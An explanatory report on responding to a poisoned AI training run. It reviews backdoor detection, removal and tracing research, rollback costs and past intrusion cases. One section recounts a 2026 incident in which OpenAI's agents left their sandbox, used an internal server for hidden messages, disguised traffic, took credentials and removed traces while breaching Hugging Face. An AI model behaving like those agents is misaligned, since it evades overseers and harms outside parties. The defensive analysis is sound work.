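The engineer's company could fine-tune a small model to see whether the 340 altered shards make it misbehave, but the test needs to include the similar text around them. The shards might work only in combination with that text, so a negative result from the shards alone would mean little. Not just any clean text will do, because the German answers fell back to zero when general instruction data replaced the number lists.

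Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples together, so their result doesn't show that clean training after an attack strengthens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained on the poison first and the clean text afterwards. A run that continues with the altered files still in its queue is more like the Clarke experiment, and a team that leaves them there to avoid alerting the intruder shouldn't count on dilution to protect the model. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models, fine-tuned them mostly by a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and did not test pretraining. One of the two models also learned the German habit from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them.

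### Searching for a backdoor and trying to remove it

Scanners in 2026 can find some backdoors, but they can't show that a model has none. If they could, the company could keep its eleven days of work.

Models tend to memorise the poisoned data they were trained on, and a scanner can use this to find backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments disturb its internal workings as a trigger would. The scanner needs the model's weights, which a laboratory has. It works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. Subtler backdoors may leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 unprompted outputs from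 a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter had anything to do with it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that when six models were fed their own output, triggers surfaced in about 2% of iterations overall and in 7% on the model where the method worked best.

Comparing weights has produced better results. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor tested. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a lower learning rate, which made each step change the weights less. A correction removed these false alarms and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. But the method judges a suspect model against clean ones, and the false alarms show that differences in training recipe can distort the comparison. A company can fine-tune several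 clean models for this purpose, but it is unlikely to have a clean frontier pretraining run that used the same recipe as the suspect one.

Other methods look for unusual inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 0.94 for detecting inputs that contain a simple trigger, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the methods compared did worse on complex triggers. Such a detector could raise an alarm when somebody uses the backdoor on a released model, but it can't show before release that a model has no backdoor, because the tester has no triggered inputs to run through it.

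Backdoor removal has worked surprisingly well in experiments. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for defenders who don't know the attacker's trigger on an 8-billion-parameter model. The defender plants a second, known backdoor, then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that the first will disappear too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36%. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's intermediate layers after its behaviour had returned to normal.

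Bouger and colleagues found similar but less consistent spillover. In one model, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence nearly always survived unless the researchers targeted them directly. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting the attack success rate from at least 95% to below 1% without knowledge of the trigger.

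These researchers could measure whether the backdoor was gone because they knew the trigger. The engineer's company doesn't know it. After the same treatment, its model could pass every test, but it also did so before, so the results wouldn't show whether the backdoor remained. Unlearning is easier when the poisoned examples are known exactly, but even then its success varied significantly with the type of attack in *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers. Unlearning makes sense as an extra precaution on a model that the company has other reasons to trust, or for a low-stakes internal tool, but it is a poor basis for releasing a model that will write code for a government.

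### How far to roll back

The more dependable remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering reached the model. Souly and colleagues successfully resumed training Pythia from its halfway point, which they could do because its developers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer states. But this was research on an open model, and laboratories have published almost nothing about rolling back a large run after an attack.

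Whether a checkpoint is clean depends on when the model first trained on something tampered with, which may be later than the day the intruder changed it. In the engineer's case, someone altered the first known shard on 11 March, but the model didn't train on any altered shard until 13 March. If the shards were the whole attack, a checkpoint from late on 12 March is clean. But the hunters also found an edit to the shared data-loading library, and an intruder can forge the date on a file. If the edit was made on 8 March, when the stolen account gained its SSH key, every checkpoint since then is suspect.

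Suppose the run began on 4 March and stopped when the hash check failed on 24 March. The company then faces these possibilities:

| What the hunters can establish | Where to restart | Days of training to repeat | Cost in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing tampered with reached the model before 13 March | Last checkpoint before 13 March | 11 | $5.28 million |
| The library edit may date from 8 March | Last checkpoint before 8 March | 16 | $7.68 million |
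| The intruder may have had access before the run began | The beginning | 20 | $9.6 million |

Each day of uncertainty about when the compromise began adds $480,000 to the cost. If the hunters can show from a trustworthy storage log that the library edit happened after 13 March, they save the company $2.4 million, which justifies paying an extra specialist to read logs. The worst case grows with the age of the run and would reach $43.2 million after ninety days. The gap between checkpoints matters much less. If the system saves one every six hours, going back to the last clean one adds at most $120,000.

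Waiting also adds to these costs. If the company lets the poisoned run continue for three more days while it investigates, it loses another $1.44 million, assuming the chips could have been doing trusted work elsewhere. The expected-cost comparison between halting and watching must weigh this loss against the value of the information gained.

Before resuming training on the whole cluster, the team should test its chosen checkpoint by starting from the previous one and replaying the steps between them on clean machines. If the weights don't match and the team can't trace the difference to a faulty chip, it has to go back to an earlier checkpoint. A match is evidence only about the replayed steps, and it doesn't show whether the recorded data was already poisoned.

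The team should next fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on clean conversations and run its scanners on that copy, since some backdoors don't appear until a model has learned to converse. After the restart, it should keep comparing the files the job receives with the verified copies. If altered files turn up again, the team has failed to remove the attacker. ByteDance's engineers allegedly kept restarting their video model's training for weeks without removing the person who was breaking it, so restarting from a different checkpoint would not have helped.

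Sometimes no clean checkpoint exists. The tampering may have begun before the run did, the surviving logs may not go back far enough, or the poison may have come in with public web data on the first day. The company then has to retrain from the beginning to get a model it can trust. But as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, retraining brings the backdoor back if unidentified poison is still in the data.

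The engineer's team recorded its hashes on 2 March, and its login records for February are missing. If the intruder was already active in February, some poisoned files may match their hashes. Before spending $9.6 million to start over, the company would have to compare the files with copies from their original sources, or leave out the ones it can't check.

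## What responders gained and lost by watching intruders

The engineer's logs aren't enough to determine whether the intruder was already inside in February, but the company might find out by leaving the intruder some access. If the intruder came back through an account nobody had suspected, the company would learn of a foothold missing from its surviving records and might be able to date the compromise from it.

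Responders rarely publish accounts of watching intruders. Four intrusions are publicly documented in enough detail to compare. Nobody chose to watch in the most recent one, so it is useful for checking how much responders can learn from records alone.

| Case | Whom the responders watched | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 1986–87 | Someone in Germany who used the laboratory's computers to reach others | About ten months | Technicians traced the calls |
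| AT&T Bell Laboratories, 1991 | A Dutch hacker, mostly in a fake environment | January to early May, with gaps | Management closed the fake environment |
| US Office of Personnel Management, 2014 | One of two intruders | 68 days | A coordinated eviction, which missed the other intruder |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nobody | AI agents spent about two and a half days inside | Staff cut the agents' network access |

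### Ten months of printouts at Berkeley

*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) gives the best evidence in favour of watching. Stoll was an astronomer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a Californian research institute with no classified work. In August 1986 the laboratory's accounts failed to balance because someone had created a user without a billing address. Staff deleted the user, but the intruder still had a system manager's powers. They left the intruder's access open and attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines, capturing almost every session, keystroke by keystroke.

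Responders needed the printouts because the intruder switched off the computers' own accounting and audit trails whenever possible. The printouts showed the intruder searching for words such as "nuclear" and "norad", and copying encrypted password files, then returning within a week with working passwords. They also revealed ways back in that the intruder had set up but not yet used. On one gateway computer, the intruder created a privileged account and left it alone for six months. Elsewhere, the intruder hid programs in the system libraries and used them almost a year later, after someone had patched the original hole. A responder who had closed that hole and checked for recent activity would probably have missed both.

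Telephone technicians also needed the intruder to stay connected, because they could trace a call only while it lasted. The intruder seldom stayed for more than a few minutes, and the trace got only as far as a German city. Stoll's team then wrote fictitious memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme, and left them where only someone with stolen privileges could read them. The intruder spent more than an hour on them, long enough for the technicians to finish the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in the memos, asking for more documents, which suggested that the intruder was passing material on.

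Some of the evidence still came from stored records. The intruder had been dialling out through the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia, and the contractor's telephone bills showed that the attacks had started many months before Berkeley noticed, so the bills dated the intrusion better than watching did. Logs kept on a separate server would now supply much of what the printers did. Responders would still need to watch the intruder to find idle footholds or trace a live connection, because both depend on what the intruder does next.

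Much of the harm fell on other people. Over the ten months, Stoll's team watched the intruder attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. Staff could disconnect the intruder if files started to disappear, and they injected fake line noise when the intruder approached something sensitive. They also alerted managers at threatened sites. Even so, the intruder unknowingly caused a physics experiment to lose data. Stoll wondered whether staying open had made the laboratory a party to attacks elsewhere, and perhaps legally responsible for the damage.

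Stoll estimated that computing, network time and tracing cost more than $100,000, about what the engineer's training run costs in five hours. Berkeley lost little by watching because the intruder mostly wanted to use the laboratory to reach military computers. An AI developer whose own weights may be the target has far more to lose.

After ten months of observation, the laboratory also still could not be sure that its systems were clean. Stoll had argued against trying to lock the intruder out early partly because nobody could be sure he would be gone. The only guarantee was to rebuild every system from source code, change all the passwords overnight and recertify more than a thousand users, which the laboratory found impractical. Instead, it deleted expired accounts, compared system programs with fresh copies where necessary, and kept monitoring. The FBI also assured the laboratory that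 this intruder would not try again.

### A fake machine at Bell Laboratories

In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick was much less impressed with the results. Cheswick helped run the internet gateway at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In January 1991, someone tried to get its password file through a well-known hole in mail software, and Cheswick sent a false one. When the same person tried to create an account on 20 January, Cheswick answered the commands by hand, pretending to be a slow and badly run computer. The intruder, whom Cheswick called Berferd, later tried to erase every file on the machine. The command never ran there, but it had worked on other people's systems.

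Cheswick then built what the team called the Jail, a closed-off area with a believable set of files and none of the programs that would have shown Berferd who else was logged in. Berferd searched it for particular programs, which Cheswick later learned contained Berferd's favourite security holes. The team also learned Berferd's typing speed and habitual mistakes, and recognised them when Berferd returned in May. That was useful for warning other sites, but it was a modest gain for several months of effort.

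Watching Berferd didn't reveal the intruder's identity. A chart of login times seemed to point to the east coast of the United States. Stanford University, whose machines Berferd was using as a base, obtained telephone traces that led to the Netherlands, where the phone company refused to go further because hacking was legal. Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University, who had hunted down a group of Dutch hackers, supplied the name, address and telephone number, but nobody could prosecute the group.

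The Jail did not harm AT&T, but Berferd used it in May to probe about a hundred other sites. Berferd broke into none of them, and only three noticed. Cheswick explained to those three that the best anyone could do was keep logs, and they agreed that the Jail should stay open. AT&T's management closed it on 3 May. Cheswick concluded that the Jail was "not worth the effort" because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure.

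Cheswick preferred a throwaway computer with real security holes and a second machine listening on the same network, with its transmit wire cut so that it couldn't reveal its presence. His colleague Steve Bellovin built such a sacrificial machine but never managed to lure anyone interesting to it. A laboratory that wants to move its intruder into a sandbox, as the NIST guide allows, faces a similar problem, because someone who already has access to the real cluster has little reason to go to the sandbox.

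Cheswick also found that a pretence quickly becomes hard to justify. On the first night he shut down the gateway and blamed a disk error, but he turned it back on after half an hour because Berferd wasn't worth delaying a night's mail. Running a decoy on 10,000 chips for half an hour would cost the engineer's company $10,000.

Cheswick defended one benefit of watching an intruder. A log of the attack shows the victim what to repair, and without one the victim should reload the whole system from the original tapes. For the engineer's company, the equivalent is retraining from the beginning at a cost of $9.6 million, so a complete record could be worth a great deal. That doesn't mean the company has to leave the intruder inside to get one.

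### The intruder nobody saw at the Office of Personnel Management

In 2014 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, held the background investigations of people with security clearances. On 20 March of that year, the government's computer emergency team warned OPM that data was leaving OPM's network. OPM decided to watch the attacker for counterintelligence, according to Krebs on Security (2016), which quotes the later congressional investigation. Congress called the attacker Hacker X1.

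The intruder OPM watched, unlike the one at Berkeley, was inside the system that held what they wanted. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) records that X1 copied documents about the computers that stored background investigations during the monitoring. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that the documents would show an attacker how the systems fitted together and might contain account or machine names. The *Cyber Aware Case Study*, training material for government staff from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, calls them a "roadmap" of OPM's network and key users.

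OPM finally decided to act when it saw X1 loading keystroke-recording software onto the workstations of several database administrators. Monitoring had given OPM a useful warning that X1 was getting close to the background files. *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) quotes Jeff Wagner, the agency's head of security operations, as saying, "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone". By then Wagner was more worried about leaving X1 in too long.

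OPM called the eviction the "Big Bang". CBS News reported that officials planned it for a three-day weekend, and the committee dates it to 27 May. Officials reset administrators' accounts, created new accounts for users whose accounts X1 had compromised, and took the affected machines offline. OPM believed it had removed its attacker, and it may have been right about X1.

Another intruder, Hacker X2, had logged in on 7 May with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a background-check contractor. X2 installed malware, created another way in and stayed through the Big Bang. The committee found that X2 took the background investigations in July and August 2014, personnel records in December, and fingerprints around 26 March 2015. OPM first noticed the intrusion in April 2015. According to ODNI, the thefts covered background information on 21.5 million people, the personnel files of 4.2 million,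 and the fingerprints of 5.6 million.

### Would an earlier eviction have stopped the second intruder?

X2 used a KeyPoint login to enter on 7 May, 48 days into the watching. That login would still have worked if OPM had carried out the Big Bang eviction in mid-April, because the eviction covered accounts that OPM connected with X1, and OPM did not suspect this one. Dark Reading reported that X2 moved through the network posing as a legitimate contractor. The committee's timeline also dates the earliest evidence of the background-files operation to December 2013, three months before OPM knew about either intruder.

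Evicting X1 sooner might have saved some of the system documents. Their loss would matter more if the attackers were working together, because X2 could then have used what X1 stole. In the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the Republican majority found that the two breaches were likely connected and thought the attackers might have been working together. But X1 took at least some of the documents while OPM was still responding to the March warning, so even a fast eviction might have come too late to save them.

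Better login security would probably have made more difference than an earlier date. The majority concluded that requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins would have "precluded continued access" by the intruder. OPM adopted this in early 2015, although federal agencies had long been required to use it. A wider search might also have helped. When OPM eventually ran a detection tool from the security company Cylance, the tool found malware throughout the network, and the majority faulted the agency for not deploying such tools sooner.

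The House Oversight Committee's Democrats rejected much of the majority's criticism in *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016). They credited OPM's own tools with finding the breach, pointed out that nobody in the intelligence community had spotted the attackers, and blamed weak security requirements for contractors. They and the majority disagreed largely over who was to blame. Both sides agreed that X2 used a contractor's credentials, which makes it harder to believe that an earlier Big Bang would have been enough.

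Watching may still have contributed to the failure by absorbing attention. Tucker blames officials' concentration on X1, while the majority pointed to gaps in OPM's defences. Both could be right. OPM spent 68 days learning about one attacker and assumed that what it learned described the whole problem. A laboratory could make the same mistake after a much shorter watch. The engineer's hunters are following two accounts, and they could understand everything those accounts did and still miss someone else using a third.

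### Rebuilding an intrusion from records at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that much of the industry uses, so an intruder there could in principle tamper with the training data of many companies at once. In July 2026 AI agents got into its production systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. By then staff had fixed the vulnerabilities, removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

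Several security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face had first said that it detected the attack by using a language model to sort alerts and then correlating the resulting signals. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

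Hugging Face therefore never deliberately watched the agents, but it still ended up with a more detailed record than OPM's watchers had of X2. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While stopping the intrusion, staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer the agents were using as a base. They matched those logs against Hugging Face's platform logs.

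The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, such as passwords and access tokens. Responders found the rest by reproducing the disguise. If they had replaced only the secrets found by the plain search, the agents would have kept the other three quarters. Hugging Face used AI for the analysis and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to handle attack code, so it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines.

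The reconstruction established most of the intrusion's scope. The agents had opened five datasets containing solutions to security tests. They had also gained the ability to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software still matched its recorded hashes. Watching the agents would not have shown as convincingly that the code was unaltered. Dubach rightly cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data was taken.

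On 16 July, Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions but still couldn't tell from them who was responsible or which model was behind the agents. The answer came from OpenAI, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attackers had used the same ones. OpenAI then realised that its own models had carried out the attack, and said so publicly on 21 July.

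The culprit was identified a week after the agents lost access, through a comparison of two companies' records. This required no further watching, but it depended on the culprit calling to ask about its credentials, which a hostile intelligence service would not have done.

### OpenAI's clean-up of 4 July

OpenAI had its own chance to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In Willison's timeline, the trouble began in May. Willison thinks this was during a training run, although Hugging Face describes the agents' task as an evaluation. Agents that were supposed to have no internet access found that they could write files to an internal server for software packages, and used it as a message board. In late June they took control of the server, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it and caused an outage.

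OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the agents' messages and fixed the flaw. On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages on the same server, and the attack that reached Hugging Face began the next day. OpenAI had acted quickly to remove the access, while OPM had monitored its intruders for 68 days, but both approaches failed for a similar reason, because responders dealt only with the access they knew about.

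This case is also a partial exception to the rule that halting a run doesn't evict the attacker. The attackers were OpenAI's own models running on OpenAI's computers, so stopping the jobs would have removed them, except for anything they had already left running elsewhere. Revoking a password could not have done so. A laboratory that suspects its own model therefore has much stronger grounds for an immediate halt than one facing a person with a stolen login.

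### How much time a machine-speed attacker leaves

Watching an intruder safely depends on being able to intervene before they do something serious. Stoll could intervene in time. If an alarm went off at four in the morning, he was logged in and talking to the FBI by 4:02. The intruder was a patient person typing at a keyboard, and staff could read each command as it arrived.

The agents at Hugging Face took 7,677 actions on 11 July, their busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, they would have taken about eleven actions in Stoll's two minutes. In a more ordinary response, an analyst spends half an hour working out what is going on and then rings an executive for permission, by which time the agents would have taken at least 160. Willison reports that the agents went from control of one small part of the system to administrator rights over several clusters in less than 13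 hours. If Hugging Face had noticed the first foothold at once and watched for a day, the agents would have gained those rights with more than 11 hours of that day left.

A company also loses time before it detects an intruder. By 13 July, when staff cut the connection, the agents were already copying data out and removing traces of their activity. Watching them longer would have led to more losses and little new information.

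Speed also makes live observation less informative. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's explanation that most of the 17,600 actions went nowhere and the successful route was hidden among them. Someone watching live would have seen mainly failures. The agents also changed channels when defenders or filters blocked them, so closing one route while leaving others open for observation would have been a poor way to contain them. According to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a post named after the company's own report, Hugging Face's engineers thought a capable person could have exploited the same weaknesses. The agents could try them all more quickly.

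A human can't react quickly enough to stop a fast attacker. The laboratory would need automatic limits that cut the connection when the attacker touches the weights or a new set of credentials, and it would have to trust those limits to work on the first attempt. Hugging Face was lucky with its attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes one of the company's engineers as saying that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, they used a mode that only simulates the result.

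AI attackers may not always move as fast as these figures suggest. The same agents took only 1,135 actions on 10 July, while they were looking around. Breached.company (2026), which reviewed the four investigations published by late August, corrects the early impression that a single agent did everything over one weekend. OpenAI's timeline goes back to May.

Poisoning also takes time to work, because even a fast intruder has to wait for the model to train on the altered files. The engineer's company has days to decide how to respond to the poisoning, but it may have only minutes if the same intruder goes back for another checkpoint.

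### What so few cases can show

Berkeley's watchers found idle footholds and traced their intruder, so watching can achieve both, but four cases can't show how often it does. Responders who expel an attacker on the first day and never hear from them again have little to write about, and an agency that watches a spy successfully may have reasons to keep quiet. Stoll remarked that everyone seems to want stories of other people's troubles but few will write about their own. The OPM case is known in such detail because it went badly enough that Congress spent a year investigating it.

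The older cases also offered unusually favourable conditions for watching. Stoll and Cheswick were curious, skilled and free to spend months on one intruder, and neither was protecting a valuable secret on the machine under attack. Watching brought Cheswick little even under those conditions, so a laboratory with an expensive run in progress should expect to need a specific reason to watch an intruder.

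None of the four cases involved responders watching an attacker poison a frontier training run. Neither did the alleged sabotage at ByteDance, where engineers worked beside the suspect for months without knowing there was anyone to watch. The intruders at Berkeley, OPM and Hugging Face were after information, and responders can see a file being copied. It is much harder to tell whether a changed file has affected what a model learned. Krebs on Security raised a related worry about OPM that came from a source in US intelligence. The attackers might have altered records as well as stealing them, perhaps to grant clearances to their own recruits, and Krebs had heard no good answer to this concern.

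Watching a poisoner might still reveal the backdoor's trigger, which no altered file contains. An attacker who has planted a backdoor will probably want to know whether it works, and the simplest test is to give a checkpoint the trigger and see what happens. If the engineer's intruder ran that test on the company's machines, someone recording the session would learn the trigger. But this intruder has already downloaded two checkpoints and can test them on machines the company can't monitor.

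## Identifying who did it, before or after the run is stopped

A company can evict an outside thief without identifying them, because new passwords and keys lock out whoever held the old ones. That doesn't work against an insider, who receives new credentials along with everyone else. In the engineer's case, somebody used the engineer's personal account to add the SSH key that later gave access to the shards. The company needs to know whether the engineer did it or somebody stole the account, but it may not have to let the intruder keep access to find out.

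Most of an investigator's questions are about things that have already happened, and the investigator can answer those just as well from preserved copies after the run stops. Watching the attacker helps when they have not yet done whatever would reveal the answer.

| Question | What preserved copies can show | What further activity could add |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples did someone poison? | Differences from a clean copy, or a trace back from a bad output | Usually nothing |
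| Which account wrote them, and when? | Storage and login logs | Little, unless logs are missing or forged |
| Who was using a stolen or shared account? | Sometimes a device, a key or an alibi | A connection to trace, or a reaction to planted information |
| Who else is involved? | Shared tools, keys and messages | Contact with an accomplice, or use of another account |
| What does the attacker want? | The content of the poison and the files they copied | What they look for next, or a test of the trigger |

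The company can choose a checkpoint to go back to once it has answered the first two questions. The other three are better reasons to watch the attacker, though the company can sometimes answer those from records too. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it by comparing records with OpenAI a week after the agents had gone.

### Tracing a bad output to the training data

If a clean backup exists, investigators can find the poisoned examples by comparing files. Tracing methods are for harder cases, such as poison that arrived with public web data before anyone computed a hash. These methods start from an error the model made and work back to the training examples that caused it.

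Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed such a method for models that sort inputs into categories. Take a road-sign model that reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign has a yellow sticker on it. The investigator needs the photograph, the wrong answer, the model and all its training data. The search then runs as follows:

1. For every training example, the software estimates how the weights in the model's final layer would shift if the model forgot that example. Poisoned examples tend to produce similar shifts.
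2. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to those shifts.
3. It makes a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training the copy to give every category equal probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. It shows the copy the stop sign. If the copy is at least as sure of the wrong answer as the original was, the forgotten cluster wasn't responsible and the software discards it.
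5. It splits what remains and repeats the test until it can discard nothing more.

The test in the fourth step is

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy that has forgotten a cluster, x is the bad input and y is the wrong answer. The loss ℓ is lower when a model is surer of y. Shan and colleagues search by groups because poison works as a group, and removing one example usually changes almost nothing.

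They tested the method on six kinds of attack against image and malware classifiers, using 1,000 bad outputs for each combination of attack and dataset. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found between 96.8% and 99.9% of the poisoned examples. The longest search, through 2.6 million photographs of faces, took about three and a half hours. In the attack where the method missed the most trigger images, the missed images had little effect on the attack. Removing them lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned images chosen at random.

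Those conditions were easier than the ones a laboratory is likely to face. The standard trigger attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, while Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, a far smaller share. Shan and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could change only the data, but the engineer's intruder edited the data-loading library. If that edit altered examples before they reached the model, the stored data might be free of poisoned examples.

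### Scoring each example's influence

A second approach gives every training example a score for its influence on a particular output. One common version compares gradients, which are the directions in which the weights would have to move to change the loss fastest:

influence of z on x = Σₜ (ηₜ / b) · ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(x; θₜ)

Here z is a training example, x is the bad output with its input, and the sum runs over saved checkpoints. At checkpoint t, the weights are θₜ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is ηₜ. The batch size is b. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z also made the model more likely to produce the bad output.

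*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a flaw in scores of this kind. Once a model has learned an example well, the example's gradient becomes very small, and so does its score, even if learning that example planted the backdoor. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this by dividing each gradient by its length and comparing only the directions. In tests on text, images and speech, the corrected score often found every malicious example without flagging a clean one.

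They also used the scores to identify the attacker's target. An attacker who can add only a few examples needs each to have a strong effect, so a targeted input should have an unusually large number of highly influential training examples. An investigator can screen a batch of inputs for that pattern without knowing which one the attacker chose. If a spam filter was poisoned against one retailer's emails, for example, the investigator can look into that retailer's competitors.

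The batch still has to include a targeted input, which for a backdoor means one that contains the trigger. The engineer's company found its problem through mismatched hashes. It has never seen the model misbehave, so it has no bad output to trace, and it doesn't know the trigger. For now, it can learn little from either method.

### Scoring contributors

Investigators usually want to know who supplied the poison, and a list of bad examples is only a step towards that. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) score the contributors themselves. In federated learning, many parties train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes to a central server. The server keeps some of those changes and, after the model produces a bad output, uses them to estimate how much each party contributed to that output.

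An honest party can score highly too. A hospital that holds thousands of scans of one disease will strongly influence any output naming that disease, including a wrong one. Jia and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, therefore calculate a second score using a random input with the same label. The hospital scores highly on both, while a poisoner scores highly on the bad output and low on the random one. In tests on five datasets, the two scores accurately separated honest parties from poisoners. Jia and colleagues also found that the two earlier methods did worse when the training data had far more examples of some categories than others, an imbalance that is extreme in web text.

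Poisoners may also split their work between several contributors. Suppose two data vendors each supply enough poison to plant the same backdoor. If an investigator makes the model unlearn either vendor's data, the other's data keeps the backdoor in place, so both vendors appear innocent. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) showed that this defeats methods based on unlearning. It instead ranks contributors by the gradients of each one's most relevant examples, and tests the ranking against ten attacks on images, text and malware.

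### Whether the methods scale to language models

All four teams worked with models that choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes open-ended text, so an investigator would first have to decide which words in an answer count as the bad output.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Scoring every document at one checkpoint takes roughly as much computing as training on those documents once, which would be about $9.6 million per checkpoint for the engineer's run so far. It helps somewhat to use only 1% of the final layer's weights, as Shan and colleagues did on their larger models, or to store compressed gradients, as Rose and colleagues do, but the model still has to process every document again. When Shan and colleagues tried an older influence method on 1.28 million images, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

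A laboratory would therefore have to narrow the search first. Scoring 340 suspect shards, or the material from one doubtful vendor, is much easier than scoring a whole pretraining set. The scanner that Microsoft described in 2026 might help by getting a model to repeat fragments of poisoned text it has memorised. An engineer could then look for such a fragment in the stored data with an ordinary text search, which takes almost no compute compared with scoring.

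Tracing could also implicate innocent data, and more computing wouldn't solve this. Shan and colleagues' test assumes that innocent data is irrelevant to the attack, but Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer one user in German only when the poisoned number lists came with clean ones. Removing the clean lists would make the German disappear, so the test would count the clean lists as responsible, and a vendor who had supplied good data could come under suspicion. This is a prediction, because Clarke and colleagues didn't try any tracing method on their models, but it is reason enough to treat a trace as a lead that other evidence has to confirm.

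### From the data to a person

A provenance record shows where each file came from and which programs changed it. Shan and colleagues point out that this record, combined with a trace, can lead investigators to an unreliable vendor or a breached server. The company can fix either problem without identifying a culprit.

For code, the review history records who proposed and who approved each change, but only for changes that went through review. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an anonymous report from December 2024 on the ByteDance case, alleges that the intern made changes inside containers, the packaged software environments in which training jobs run, where version control didn't record them. A change missing from the review history still narrows the search, because whoever made it could write directly to the machine, and usually far fewer people can do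 that than can propose code.

Access logs then connect the change to an account. If the account is shared, the SSH key may narrow down who made the change, since login logs can record which key opened each session. Connecting the account to a person is harder. In the engineer's case, the unfamiliar network address suggests a thief, but an engineer who wanted to look like a victim would use an unfamiliar address too. Records that a password thief couldn't control are more useful. Investigators could check whether the engineer's laptop holds the private half of the new key, whether the engineer's phone approved the login, and where the engineer was at the time. If the engineer was on a flight without internet access, someone else added the key, though the engineer might still have given that person the password.

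### How ByteDance's team found the intern

ByteDance has confirmed fairly little beyond the intern's dismissal in August 2024. That October it denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports that the company also called online claims about 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". An internal notice of 5 November, quoted by the news site 凤凰网, gave the dates and a motive.

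The intern has since given a different version, and former colleagues a third:

| | ByteDance | The intern | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What | Wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs | Used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze one fellow intern's jobs | Secretly altered data and training code in two projects |
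| Why | Unhappy with how the team shared its resources | Angry that the fellow intern was stopping other people's jobs | Targeted the project that was getting more computing |
| Effect | Wasted resources, with no harm to commercial work | Hurt one person's experiments and wasted colleagues' time | Months of lost work for both projects and their support staff |

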